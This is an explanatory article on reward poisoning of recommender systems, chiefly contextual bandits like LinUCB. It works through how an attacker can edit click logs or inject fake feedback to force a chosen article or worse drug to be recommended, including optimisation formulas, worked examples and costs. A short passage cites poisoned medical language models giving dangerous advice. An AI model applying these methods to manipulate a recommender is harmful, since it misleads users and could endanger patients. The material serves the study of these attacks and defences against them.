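# Reward poisoning of recommendation systems, and whether attackers need control of training labels

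## How does a recommender learn from feedback, and what can an attacker change?

A recommender system, or recommender, is a program that chooses which items to show a user and learns from the user's response. News sites use recommenders to pick articles, and shops use them to pick products. The site usually records the response as a single number, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click, or a rating from one to five stars. Researchers call this number the reward. Reward poisoning means changing the recorded rewards so that the program learns what the attacker wants it to learn. This can change what the site shows to people who have never had contact with the attacker.

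Early work on these attacks assumed a powerful attacker, often one who could edit any record. Real attackers tend to have less power. They may control a few fake accounts, or they may only be able to submit an article and wait for genuine readers to react to it. What each kind of attacker can achieve depends partly on how the recommender uses clicks.

### The recommendation loop

The New York Times publishes more than 250 stories a day and has 50 to 60 places for them on its home page, according to Nieman Lab's *How The New York Times incorporates editorial judgment in algorithms* (2024). Take a simpler news site with one featured slot, the case that Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, worked out for Yahoo's front page. Each visit goes like this:

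1. A reader arrives, and the site turns what it knows about her (location, age, past reading) into a list of numbers, the context.
2. The site picks one article from its current pool and displays it. Each article in the pool is an arm, a word borrowed from slot machines.
3. The reader clicks, for a reward of 1, or does not, for a reward of 0.
4. The site stores the context, the arm and the reward together, and revises its estimates.

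A learner that works this way is a contextual bandit. On a log of over 33 million Yahoo events, Li and colleagues found that their version, LinUCB, drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit that ignored the context. The algorithm is still in live use. *Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers at the retailer Target use it to rank product suggestions. The arms are 18 rows of suggestions, and the program ranks seven of them on each product page. In a live test of almost two weeks, it raised the click-through rate on the web by 4.9% over a fixed order.

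The site learns what the reader did with the article it displayed, but not what she would have done with the others. A program that learns to classify photographs gets the right answer for every training picture, whereas the news site gets one number about one article, and its earlier choices determine which articles it has numbers for. The log of these numbers is therefore biased towards whatever algorithm the site currently runs, as Ma, Jun and colleagues (2018) point out in *Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits*, which showed how to hijack such a site through its stored rewards.

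This is why the site must explore by sometimes showing an article that does not look like the best one. Suppose a good article gets no clicks from its first three readers. A program that always displays the current favourite will never show it again, so the bad estimate will never be corrected. One simple remedy is the $\epsilon$-greedy rule, which displays a random article with some small probability $\epsilon$ and the favourite otherwise. According to *Optimization of Epsilon-Greedy Exploration* (2025), production systems often use simple uniform exploration like this, partly because of engineering constraints and partly because it works with any underlying model.

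The same gap in the data helps an attacker, because once poisoned records have pushed a good article out of the slot, it receives few genuine clicks to offset them.

### How the site scores an article

LinUCB explores less randomly than $\epsilon$-greedy. It scores each article by adding an uncertainty bonus to its estimated reward, then displays the article with the highest score. This is the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule.

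The estimate assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in the context. Write $x_t$ for the context of the reader at visit $t$, a column of $d$ numbers, and $\theta_a$ for the unknown column of $d$ weights that belongs to article $a$. If the site displays article $a_t$, the reward is

$$r_t = x_t^\top \theta_{a_t} + \eta_t,$$

where $\eta_t$ is random noise and $\top$ turns a column into a row, so that $x_t^\top \theta_{a_t}$ multiplies matching entries and adds them up. The site estimates the weights by ridge regression, which in Ma and colleagues' notation is

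$$\hat\theta_a = V_a^{-1} X_a^\top y_a, \qquad \text{with } V_a = \lambda I + X_a^\top X_a.$$

Here $X_a$ is a table with one row for each past visit at which the site displayed article $a$, each row holding that reader's context. The column $y_a$ holds the rewards from those same visits. $I$ is the $d \times d$ identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a positive number that pulls the weights towards zero when there is little data. At the next visit the site displays

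$$a_t = \arg\max_a \left\{ x_t^\top \hat\theta_a + \alpha_a \sqrt{x_t^\top V_a^{-1} x_t} \right\}.$$

The first term is the predicted reward for this reader. The square root is large when few earlier readers of article $a$ resembled her, and $\alpha_a$ sets how much that uncertainty counts. Li and colleagues use $\alpha = 1 + \sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/2}$, which ensures that the true expected reward differs from the estimate by at most the bonus, with probability at least $1-\delta$. This guarantee assumes that the rewards are independent given the contexts, so it covers noise but not deliberate edits to $y_a$.

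To see how the two terms behave, suppose every reader has the same context, the single number 1, and let $\lambda = 1$ and $\alpha = 1$. The estimate is then the number of clicks divided by one more than the number of displays, and the bonus is one over the square root of that denominator.

| | Displays | Clicks | Estimate | Bonus | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Article A | 99 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
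| Article B | 3 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The site displays B because it has so little data on B. Now suppose an attacker wants A in the slot. If he can only rewrite stored rewards, he can change the estimates but not the bonuses, since $y_a$ appears only in the first term (for the usual choices of $\alpha_a$). B's rewards are already zero, so he has to turn 31 of A's recorded non-clicks into clicks, which raises A's score to 0.51. If he can instead add records, he needs only 22 fake visits in which B is shown and not clicked. These leave B's estimate at zero and shrink its bonus until its score falls just below 0.20. The number of records an attacker must change or add therefore depends on his kind of access, and more intrusive access does not always reduce that number.

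Sites rarely recompute the estimates after every click. Ma and colleagues describe updates every few hours or overnight, with a fixed policy in between. Rath and colleagues retrain their model daily on a moving window of recent days. In such a system, a poisoned record affects the model only from the next update until the record drops out of the window.

### Rating-based recommenders

Many recommenders do not use bandits. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits* (Garcelon, Tarbouriech and colleagues, 2020) names matrix factorisation and bandits as the two most common approaches, and the New York Times built both, according to an O'Reilly conference talk description. Matrix factorisation is a form of collaborative filtering, which recommends to each user what similar users liked. It starts from a large, mostly empty table with a row for every user and a column for every item. The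 program finds a short list of numbers for each user and each item so that combining a user's list with an item's list reproduces the known entries, then uses these lists to predict the missing ones. Li and colleagues judged that this works well where users' histories overlap a lot and the stock of items hardly changes. It does badly on breaking news, where both the article and the reader may be new.

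*A Practical Algorithm for Feature-Rich, Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2026) reports that neural-network recommenders, which learn more complicated versions of those lists, have since become the more common kind. It also warns that the popular designs do not explore at all and can get stuck in a poor policy.

For an attacker, the two systems differ mostly in the form of the fake data. A fake user adds a row to a rating-based system's table, and his ratings affect the numbers for every item he rates. A fake visit to a bandit adds a row to $X_a$ and a matching entry to $y_a$. Both systems use other people's records to help determine what a reader sees, so an attacker can influence her recommendations without tampering with her account.

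### The reward is the label

In supervised learning, a program trains on pairs of an input and a label, such as a photograph and the word "dog", or an email and the verdict "spam". A bandit's log has the same structure, with the context as the input and the reward as the label. Li and colleagues refer to the rows of the table as training inputs and the clicks as the response vector, and ridge regression treats them just as it would labelled examples. Controlling a recommender's training labels therefore means controlling its feedback.

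When an annotator labels a photograph of a dog, a second person can check the label. A recommender's labels come from its users' behaviour, though, and there is no correct answer to check a click against. If a fake account skips an article, the record accurately shows the skip, even though it doesn't reflect a real reader's interest. The site cannot show the article to another annotator to find out whether the account should have clicked.

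### Four grades of access

Attackers differ in which records they can reach and in whether they decide the label.

| What the attacker can do | Who decides the label | On a news site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rewrite anyone's recorded feedback | The attacker, on any record | An intruder edits the day's click log before the nightly update |
| Add feedback of their own | The attacker on the added records, genuine readers on the rest | Fake accounts visit and click |
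| Relabel a fixed set of examples | The attacker, within that set only | A contractor who rates articles for relevance reverses some ratings |
| Supply inputs that others label | Someone honest, on every record | A writer submits an article and real readers react to it |

Rewriting rewards is the most direct form of reward poisoning. Ma and colleagues consider an attacker who breaks into the site's servers at night, after the day's clicks are in and before the update. Garcelon and colleagues consider one who sits between the reader and the site and can change each reward as it passes. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, object that nobody outside a restaurant app can keep overwriting the ratings of thousands of real customers. This seems right for most outsiders, but it applies less to an insider or someone who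 has already broken in.

An outsider can register accounts. Zeng and colleagues' attacker leaves genuine feedback alone and adds fabricated records, each with a reward that the system accepts as valid, such as a click or a star rating. Click fraud in online advertising works this way. This attacker is weaker than the intruder because he cannot change other users' records, but stronger because he can submit feedback on any item at any time. Someone who alters rewards in transit has to wait for the site to display the article he cares about.

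Relabelling is the classic attack on classifiers. NIST (2025), the American standards institute, uses the term label flipping for training examples with incorrect or altered labels. The line between relabelling and rewriting is blurry, because Ma and colleagues' intruder also works on a fixed dataset. But he can alter any reward in the log, while an annotator can reverse labels only in her own batch, whose contents she did not choose.

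An attacker who only supplies inputs doesn't control their labels. NIST calls this restriction a label limit and poisoning under it clean-label poisoning. Its example is malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a shared database and antivirus software labels it. The name "clean-label" comes from *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018), which suggests that an attacker could leave a doctored image on the web for a program that collects training data to pick up.

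Garcelon and colleagues also study an attacker who alters the context, so that a recommender site receives a false description of the reader but records her real response as the reward. Nobody has tampered with the reward, but the site stores it with a description that does not fit her. A site that verifies every click has therefore still not verified the context stored with it. In the image case, by contrast, the labeller sees the doctored picture itself and labels it correctly.

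How much an attacker knows is separate from what he can change. Ma and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge of the algorithm and the whole log, while Shafahi and colleagues assume he knows the network but not the training data. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems*, note that attackers on commercial recommenders usually see neither the algorithm nor the data, and must also stay within a budget and avoid detection.

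### Poisoning, evasion and the choice of victim

All four grades concern training data. Evasion instead changes an input when the system is used, without changing what the system has learned, as when a spammer misspells words to get past a filter. Shafahi and colleagues explain why evasion may not be enough. A retailer who wants a filter to block a competitor's emails cannot edit those emails, so she has to change the filter, which she can try to do by sending emails that end up in its training set.

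If a recommender keeps learning while in use, a single attack can be both evasion and poisoning. Garcelon and colleagues consider malware on a reader's computer that alters her browsing history. The site then picks an article based on the false history, which is evasion. It also stores that history with her response to the article and trains on the pair, which is poisoning.

Some attackers want to make the whole system worse. Wang and colleagues attribute this goal mostly to the platform's competitors, and NIST notes that such attacks usually show up in ordinary accuracy figures. A targeted attack is narrower and may hardly change overall accuracy. The target can be a single arm in a single context, as when Ma and colleagues' attacker wants a particular article to reach readers from certain political bases, or one arm for nearly everybody, as when a seller wants to promote a product. In this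 literature, "a chosen user" means a context. In the Yahoo data that Ma and colleagues used, six numbers describe each reader, and many different people can share the same six.

### What counts as harmful

In most of these papers, the attacker's goal is to make the system choose a bad option, which requires a computable definition of "bad". Ma and colleagues target the arm with the lowest UCB score for the chosen reader before the attack, which is the one the site ranks last. Zeng and colleagues target the arm with the lowest true expected reward because it is the hardest to promote, so their arguments also cover every easier target.

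The two definitions can disagree. In the two-article example above, article A has the better click record but the lower score, only because its estimated click rate is already more certain. Neither definition measures the reader's welfare. A false story that everyone clicks ranks very high by both, and an accurate report on pension rules may well rank last. An experiment that forces the last-ranked article into the slot therefore shows how far an attacker can overturn the site's ranking, but it is a poor measure of harm to readers. It would be a better measure of harm in medical treatment allocation, another use of contextual bandits that Ma and colleagues list, if the reward records how well a patient responded.

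## How can altered reward records force a recommender to pick the worst option?

An attacker who can edit a recommender's stored rewards can usually make it show any chosen article to any chosen reader. Ma and colleagues worked out how to find the smallest edit that does this to a contextual bandit. Between two updates, the attacker chooses a target context $x^*$ and a target arm $a^*$ (an article), then rewrites rewards so that readers with that context will see that article until the next update. In their experiments, the target is always the article that the site ranks last for that context.

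Anyone who can rewrite a log can normally read it, so assuming that the attacker has read the whole log adds little. Assuming that he knows the algorithm is a bigger step. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does not assume this, but its attacker only wants the system to learn a poor policy and does not choose what it ends up recommending.

### Finding the smallest edit

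The attacker adds a column of changes $\Delta_a$ to the rewards $y_a$ of each article $a$. At the next update, the site computes its weights from the altered rewards:

$$\hat\theta_a = V_a^{-1} X_a^\top (y_a + \Delta_a).$$

He wants the target article to have the highest score for $x^*$, and he wants the changes to be small so that nobody notices them. Ma and colleagues measure their size by adding up the squares of all the changes, which gives this problem:

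$$\min_{\Delta} \sum_a \|\Delta_a\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad x^{*\top}\hat\theta_{a^*} + \alpha_{a^*}\|x^*\|_{V_{a^*}^{-1}} \;\ge\; \xi + x^{*\top}\hat\theta_a + \alpha_a\|x^*\|_{V_a^{-1}} \quad \text{for every } a \neq a^*.$$

Here $\|x^*\|_{V_a^{-1}}$ is short for the square root in the UCB rule, and $\xi$ is a small positive margin that the attacker chooses (0.001 in the experiments).

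Each stored reward has a fixed weight in the score. For article $a$, these weights form the column $g_a = X_a V_a^{-1} x^*$, and the edit changes the article's score by $g_a^\top \Delta_a$. The attacker leaves the contexts alone, so neither $g_a$ nor the uncertainty bonus changes. Every constraint is therefore linear in the changes, so any blend of two edits that work also works. The sum of squared changes has a single lowest point over such a set. This makes the problem a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve. Ma and colleagues note that an attacker who could also add or delete records might have to search through combinations of records instead.

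The margin is there so that a smallest successful edit can exist. If the target only had to score strictly higher than its rivals, the attacker could always make any successful edit slightly smaller and still succeed.

When there is a single rival $a$, and its score is ahead of the target's by $G$, the solution has a simple form. The attacker changes each reward in proportion to its weight, in the direction that helps the target, and the sum of squared changes is

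$$\frac{(G + \xi)^2}{\|g_{a^*}\|_2^2 + \|g_a\|_2^2}.$$

Liu and Shroff (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, set up the same kind of program for bandits that ignore context and keep one average reward per article. The attack works against UCB and $\epsilon$-greedy, although the attacker cannot control the visits on which $\epsilon$-greedy picks at random. With 20 articles and random picks on 10% of visits, the target would appear on 90.5% of visits. Liu and Shroff also attack Thompson sampling, which draws a plausible average reward for each article from its records and displays the article with the highest draw. The exact probability that the target has the highest draw is an awkward integral, so they replace it with a simpler condition that guarantees a high enough probability.

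### A worked example with two articles

Suppose a site has two articles and, as before, a context that is always the single number 1, with $\lambda = 1$. The site has shown each article 99 times. Readers clicked A 20 times and B 10 times, so the estimates are 20/100 = 0.20 and 10/100 = 0.10. The articles have the same number of records, so their bonuses are equal and the site shows A.

An intruder who wants B in the slot can turn 11 of B's recorded non-clicks into clicks. B's estimate rises to 0.21, and the site switches. (Ten would only produce a tie.)

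The quadratic program gives a very different edit. Every record has the same weight, 1/100, so the smallest edit that gives B the same lead of 0.01 adds 1/18 to each of B's rewards and subtracts 1/18 from each of A's. B ends up at 0.155 and A at 0.145.

| | Turn 11 of B's non-clicks into clicks | Shift all 198 rewards by 1/18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Records changed | 11 (5.6%) | 198 (100%) |
| Sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 11 | 11 |
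| Sum of squared changes | 11 | 0.61 |
| Effort ratio | 0.61 | 0.14 |

The effort ratio in the last row is Ma and colleagues' measure of how much the attacker had to change the rewards. It is the square root of the sum of squared changes, divided by the square root of the sum of squared original rewards.

The total amount of change is 11 in both columns, but squaring makes many small changes count for less than a few large ones, so the optimal edit slightly changes every useful record. A click log cannot store one-eighteenth of a click or the minus one-eighteenth that A's non-clicks would become. If the reward were reading time in minutes, this edit would be possible and probably hard to spot.

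Either edit puts B in the slot for only one update period. With $\alpha = 1$, B's score after the 11 flips is 0.31 and A's is 0.30. If readers keep clicking B 10% of the time, its score falls back below A's after seven more genuine displays. A site that updates nightly would show B all day and return to A the next morning, unless the intruder altered the records again.

*Beyond Reward Suppression* (Zeng, Poon and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who acts only once, before the system goes live, and who adds fake records instead of editing existing ones. If the target option's true reward is close to the lowest possible value, the attacker needs a number of fake records that grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$ to make a UCB bandit choose it in all $T$ rounds, because genuine feedback keeps diluting the fake records.

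### Which readers are out of reach?

For some readers, no edit to the rewards will work. Ma and colleagues prove that the attacker cannot make $a^*$ win by the margin $\xi$ for a context $x$ if and only if some rival $a$ meets both of these conditions:

1. $X_{a^*}x = 0$ and $X_a x = 0$.
2. $\alpha_{a^*}\|x\|_{V_{a^*}^{-1}} < \xi + \alpha_a\|x\|_{V_a^{-1}}$.

Under condition 1, the reader's context is at right angles to the context of everyone who has seen either article. The stored rewards therefore have zero weight in her predictions, so both articles have an estimate of zero and only the bonuses affect which article is chosen. Under condition 2, the rival's bonus is large enough to stop the target from winning by the margin.

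Suppose a site represents readers on computers as (1, 0) and readers on phones as (0, 1), and has shown articles A and B only to readers on computers. For a reader on a phone, the site predicts a reward of zero for both articles, whatever the attacker writes in the log. If the site then shows B to one reader on a phone, the attacker can raise the recorded reward if B is his target, or lower it if B is the rival.

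When condition 1 holds, each bonus reduces to $\alpha_a\|x\|_2/\sqrt{\lambda}$. LinUCB uses the same $\alpha$ for every article, so the two bonuses are equal and condition 2 also holds. Under LinUCB, then, the attacker cannot make the recommender pick the target for a reader if and only if condition 1 holds for the target and at least one other article.

More historical data usually leaves fewer readers safe, because each new record can only shrink the set of contexts that satisfy condition 1. Yahoo describes each reader with six numbers, so six sufficiently different past readers of the target article are enough to leave only the all-zero context safe. In one exception, a small example with four articles and three-number contexts, Ma and colleagues added one record, and the set of contexts protected by one rival article shrank from a disc to a line segment. The segment extended beyond the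 old disc, so a few contexts gained protection from this rival. With enough data, such exceptions disappear, and the attacker can pick essentially any reader.

The theorem assumes that a reward can be any real number, which is a serious limitation for click data. On the one-context site, with Li and colleagues' $\alpha$ of about 2.36 for $\delta = 0.05$, a new article with no records scores 2.36. If the attacker turns all 99 of his target's records into clicks, the target still scores only 0.99 + 0.24 = 1.23. The attack is feasible under the theorem because he could enter a reward of 300 for a single visit, but 300 isn't a valid entry in a click log. He would have to wait until the site had shown the new article three times, then record all three visits as non-clicks, which would lower its score to 1.18, below the target's.

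A feasible attack can still require many edits. With 999 records per article and the same estimates of 0.20 and 0.10, the intruder needs 101 flips instead of 11, which is still about 5% of the log. Extra data therefore makes the attack possible against more readers, but the work grows in proportion to the data. The number of edits matters most when the attacker has to keep altering rewards as the system learns. For that case, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Can You Poison Rewards?* that some targets are out of reach for any attacker whose total edits must shrink towards zero as a share of the rounds, even if the learner has no special defences.

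### Synthetic readers and Yahoo's front page

Ma and colleagues first tested the attack on synthetic data with five arms, contexts of ten numbers and 1,000 past records. The victim was OFUL, a UCB algorithm in which $\alpha_a$ grows with the amount of data on each arm. They ran 100 trials, each with new data and a new target reader, and every attack succeeded.

In one trial, the five arms scored 0.204, 0.097, 0.959, 0.507 and 0.818 before the attack, so the bandit would have chosen the third. The attacker's target was the second, which had the lowest score. The attack changed the scores to 0.204, 0.605, 0.604, 0.507 and 0.604. It raised the target's score and lowered the top two just until the target led them by the required margin. The attacker left the other two arms alone because their scores were already low enough.

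The attacker edited each record according to how similar its context was to the target reader's. To lower a leading arm's predicted reward for that reader, the attacker cut the arm's rewards from similar contexts and raised its rewards from opposite ones. Rewards from opposite contexts have negative weights in $g_a$, so raising them also lowers the prediction.

The median effort ratio over the 100 trials was 0.26. Ma and colleagues wrongly take this to mean that the attacker needs to manipulate only about 26% of the rewards. The ratio compares the overall size of the changes with that of the original rewards, not the number of records changed. In the two-article example, the thin edit has a ratio of 0.14 and changes every record, while the 11 flips have a ratio of 0.61 and change 5.6% of them. Rewards in the synthetic test could take any value, so the optimal edit there would also have been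 thin and changed nearly every record of the arms involved.

The test on Yahoo's click log is more informative because the rewards had to stay at 0 or 1. Ma and colleagues used a period of just over three hours on 1 May 2009, when the pool of 20 articles did not change. Finding the fewest flips exactly would be a hard combinatorial problem, so they first let each altered reward take any value between 0 and 1 and solved the quadratic program. They then rounded values above a threshold up to 1 and the rest down to 0, tried 10,000 thresholds, and kept the successful one with the fewest flips, though a better search might find an attack that needs fewer.

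They attacked three contexts: the most frequent in the test data, one in the middle and the rarest. All three attacks succeeded.

| Target context | Visits in the test data | Rewards flipped | Test visits for which the chosen article changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most frequent | 5,508 | 82 | 54% |
| Middle | 106 | 9 | 7.5% |
| Rarest | 1 | 19 | 50% |

In every case, the attacker changed non-clicks on the target article to clicks and left other articles' records unchanged. The most frequent context probably needed the most flips because the log held many similar readers, which gave each reward less weight.

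Ma and colleagues describe the 82 flips as 1.0% of the 8,000 training records. Most of those records are non-clicks, so the flips would raise the site's total clicks by about a third, all of it on one article. The paper does not give the number of clicks, but the effort ratios imply it. With rewards of 0 and 1, each ratio is the square root of flips per click, and all three reported values (0.572, 0.189 and 0.275) give about 251 clicks. The nine flips for the middle context would raise the total by less than 4%.

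The paper's data sizes do not add up. It describes 243,667 visits, with the first 8,000 used for training and the remaining 163,667 for testing, but 243,667 minus 8,000 is 235,667. A training set of 80,000 would make the total correct, but the printed percentages fit 8,000, so it is unclear which number is wrong. If the training set did hold 80,000 visits, the attacker changed an even smaller share of it than the paper reports.

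### What happens to other readers

The last column of the Yahoo table shows what Ma and colleagues call side effects. An article's predictions for all readers use the same weights, so changing those weights to target one context also changes the predictions for others. The attack on the rarest context targeted one visit out of 163,667 but changed the chosen article for about 82,500 visits.

The attacker edited only the target article's records, so no other article's score changed. Every changed choice was therefore a switch to or from the target article, and adding clicks should mostly cause switches to it. In two of the three attacks, an article that ranked last for one kind of reader probably became the recommender's choice for about half the audience. That would suit a seller promoting a product, but not an attacker trying to reach one small group unnoticed.

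The site could look for these side effects by running the old and new policies on the same readers before each update and raising an alarm if too many choices differ. A switch to one article for half of all readers should stand out, but a change of 7.5% might not, because preferences on a news site shift from day to day even without an attack. Ma and colleagues did not measure how large those ordinary shifts are.

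Ma and colleagues also ran synthetic tests with contexts spread evenly in all directions. With five arms, the median side effect fell from 44% to 9% and then 3.5% as they increased the number of features. They warn that real systems with many features may therefore show few side effects. This is plausible, but evenly spread contexts favor that result because two random directions in high dimensions are almost at right angles, so an edit aimed at one hardly affects the other. Real readers cluster, as the 5,508 visits with the same context suggest, so an attack on one reader is likely to affect similar readers too.

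Ma and colleagues leave open how an attacker might limit side effects. Their set-up allows one option, which is to add constraints that keep the current article on top for each reader the attacker wants to leave undisturbed. These constraints are also linear, so the problem remains a convex quadratic program. However, they could make the edit larger, and with enough of them there may be no solution.

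### Medical treatment

The same algebra would apply to medical treatment. If A and B are drugs and the clicks are recoveries, 11 false recoveries would make the recommender choose the worse drug. But Ma and colleagues did not test their attack on medical treatment, and nobody else appears to have altered the stored rewards of a bandit that allocates treatments. There is no direct evidence on how well this would work with real patient records, or how badly patients would fare.

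The closest experiments concern warfarin, a blood thinner with a narrow safe range between doses that allow clots and doses that cause bleeding. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) trained linear models on real records to predict each patient's dose, and added fake patients whose characteristics and doses the attacker chose. Under LASSO, a common form of linear regression, the predicted dose changed by at least 139% for half of the patients when fake patients made up 20% of the training data, and by at least 75% for half of them when fake patients made up 8%.

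Müller, Kowatsch and Böttinger needed far fewer fake records in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Regression Learning and Corresponding Defenses* (2020). Their attacker, who does not know which model the victim uses, takes patients from a separate dataset and moves each one's dose to the opposite end of the plausible range. They added 2% fake records because each of the 59 contributors to the real warfarin dataset had supplied 1.7% of it on average. For the median model, the share of patients whose predicted dose was within 20% of the right one fell by about 21%. The attack had almost no effect on Huber regression, which limits the influence of outlying records.

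In both experiments, the attacker wrote the label, which was the dose the model learned to predict. Unlike a treatment bandit, which only observes the outcome of the dose it gave, these models had the right dose for every genuine patient. Once a bandit had stopped giving the right dose, it would collect little evidence against the false records.

Hospitals often cannot try a doubtful treatment policy on patients, so they estimate its value from old records, which an attacker could also corrupt. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Off-Policy Policy Evaluation Methods* (Lobo, Singh and colleagues, 2024) showed that small changes to those records can make the estimate badly wrong, which could get a harmful policy approved. In a simulator of HIV treatment, the paper reports an error of more than 340% after corrupting 3% to 5% of the records, but the matching entry in its results gives the corrupted fraction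 as 1.0, so the true share is uncertain. The attack altered the patients' recorded condition and left the rewards unchanged. For two of the five estimation methods, the estimates stayed within 1% of their original values in both the HIV simulator and a cancer simulator.

The clearest examples of dangerous advice come from language models. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* reports that attacked models recommended ibuprofen for patients with renal disease and MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers, though these models were not recommenders that learn from patient outcomes. *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, a review, lists success rates of 60% to 75% for attacks that injected synthetic feedback into the kind of language model that might support clinical decisions. All the review's success rates come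 from laboratory experiments.

The data for a direct test already exist. *Optimizing Warfarin Dosing Using Contextual Bandit* (2024) uses the records of 5,700 warfarin patients to train a bandit with three arms, for low, medium and high doses. Researchers could run Ma and colleagues' quadratic program on the bandit's rewards, then count how many patients the poisoned bandit would start on the wrong dose, because the records include the dose physicians settled on after several weeks of adjustment. The test would not show how many of those patients would come to harm, since physicians would normally go on adjusting the dose.

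## How much feedback must an attacker alter while a recommender is learning?

Genuine clicks soon undo an edit to a stored log, so an attacker who wants to keep an article in the slot for months must keep altering rewards as they arrive. Against a standard bandit algorithm, the attacker needs to alter only a small fraction of the feedback.

Jun, Ma and colleagues published the first such attack on UCB and $\epsilon$-greedy in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (2018). In each round, their attacker sees which article the bandit displayed and the genuine reward, then either passes the reward on or changes it before the bandit updates its estimates.

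This bandit does not use context, so each article has a single true average reward, which the attacker does not know. The size of the attack is the sum of the absolute values of the attacker's changes to the rewards, so erasing one click adds 1.

An attack succeeds if the bandit displays the target arm in $T - o(T)$ of the $T$ rounds and the total change to the feedback is also $o(T)$. Here $o(T)$ means any quantity whose share of $T$ approaches zero as $T$ grows, such as $\sqrt{T}$ but not $T/100$. The target's share of displays therefore approaches 100%, while the average change per round approaches zero. Both conditions describe the long run, so an attack can meet them and still achieve little in the first thousand visits.

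### Why good learners are cheap to attack

The attacker can make the target look best by raising its rewards or by lowering its rivals' rewards. A successful attack keeps the target on display nearly all the time, so an attacker who raises its rewards must alter feedback in nearly every round, and the total alteration grows in proportion to the number of rounds, $T$. An attacker who lowers the rivals' rewards alters feedback only when the bandit displays a rival, which a good bandit soon stops doing because the rivals look bad.

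In Jun and colleagues' version of UCB, an article's score in round $t$ is its average recorded reward plus a bonus of $3\sigma\sqrt{\ln t / N}$. Here $N$ is the number of times the bandit has displayed the article, and $\sigma$ measures the noise in the rewards. A value of 0.5 is large enough for any reward between 0 and 1. Suppose the attacker holds a rival's recorded average 0.5 below the target's. The bandit displays the rival only if its bonus makes up the difference, which requires

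$$3 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N}} \ge 0.5, \qquad \text{or} \qquad N \le 9 \ln t.$$

That allows about 62 displays of the rival in a thousand rounds and 124 in a million. The true numbers are a little lower because the target has a small bonus of its own. Each further display needs $\ln t$ to rise by 1/9, which means the round number must grow by about 12%.

If readers actually prefer the rival by 0.3, the attacker must lower the rival's rewards by an average of 0.8 to create the apparent gap of 0.5.

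| | 1,000 rounds | 1,000,000 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Displays of the rival | 62 | 124 |
| Share of all rounds | 6.2% | 0.012% |
| Cost of lowering the rival's rewards | 50 | 99 |
| Cost of raising the target's rewards instead | 750 | 800,000 |

The general argument uses regret, the expected reward that a learner loses by not always choosing the best arm. A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks to zero, and UCB's total regret grows only as fast as $\log T$. The attacker makes the target the best arm in the data the bandit receives. A bandit with low regret on those data rarely displays anything else, so the attacker needs few edits.

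An attacker must alter more feedback when the recommender explores more than it needs to. If a site never reduces its share of random picks, rival items keep appearing at a steady rate, and the attacker must keep lowering their rewards to stop genuine clicks from restoring their averages. The total change to rewards then grows linearly with the number of rounds. Jun and colleagues show that it grows only logarithmically against $\epsilon$-greedy, assuming the usual schedule, in which the share of random picks at round $t$ falls in proportion to $1/t$.

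### Attacking without knowing the true rewards

An attacker who knew every article's true average could subtract just enough from each rival. If he guesses a single amount to subtract, the attack works only if the guess exceeds the largest gap between a rival and the target, and a guess that is far too large wastes effort. Jun and colleagues' attacker learns the gaps as he goes, since he sees the genuine rewards. Against $\epsilon$-greedy, whenever the bandit displays a rival, he lowers the reward until the rival's recorded average is at least $2\beta(N)$ below the target's, where $N$ is now the number of times the bandit has displayed the target and

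$$\beta(N) = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{N} \ln \frac{\pi^2 K N^2}{3\delta}}.$$

With $K$ articles, this is a limit on how far the average of $N$ genuine rewards can lie from the true average. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it holds for every article and round at once. The attacker never edits the target's rewards, so the target's average can still fall by chance. A margin of twice this limit ensures that it does not fall below a rival's.

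Against UCB, the attacker subtracts a further amount $\Delta_0$, which corresponds to the 0.5 gap in the example. The bandit then displays each rival at most $2 + (9\sigma^2/\Delta_0^2)\ln T$ times.

In simulations with two articles, $\epsilon$-greedy displayed the worse article in 9,994 of 10,000 rounds under attack, compared with 6 rounds without the attack. UCB displayed the worse article in all but two of ten million rounds under attack, compared with 156 rounds without it. Most of the total change to the feedback came near the start.

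Two displays in ten million rounds is far below the numbers in the table because the simulated rewards could take any value, which let the attacker make a few very large edits. With $\sigma = 0.5$, holding a rival to two displays in a million rounds requires pushing its average reward about 3.9 below the target's. The attacker leaves the first reward alone, so he has to subtract roughly 8 from the second. Zuo (2020), in *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits*, found an attack whose total change to the rewards grows only as $\sqrt{\log T}$, and proved that this total cannot grow much more slowly for any successful attack on UCB. As $T$ rises from a million rounds to a billion, $\sqrt{\ln T}$ rises only from 3.7 to 4.6.

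Edits of that size are impossible with click data, because a rival's recorded click rate cannot fall below zero. The apparent gap between the target and a rival therefore cannot exceed the target's own click rate. If readers click the target 10% of the time, the limit on displays becomes $225 \ln T$ for each rival. After a thousand rounds this limit is more than a thousand displays, so it does not yet guarantee the attacker anything. After a million rounds it is about 3,100 per rival, or 59,000 in total for a site with 20 articles. If a fifth of the readers shown those rivals click, the attacker has to erase about 12,000 clicks. This is only 1.2% of the feedback, but much more than the theory for unlimited rewards suggests.

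Jun and colleagues left attacks on rewards limited to a fixed range for later work. In *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (2023), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues presented an attack on UCB that works when every reward is 0 or 1. The total change the attacker makes to the rewards grows more slowly than the number of rounds.
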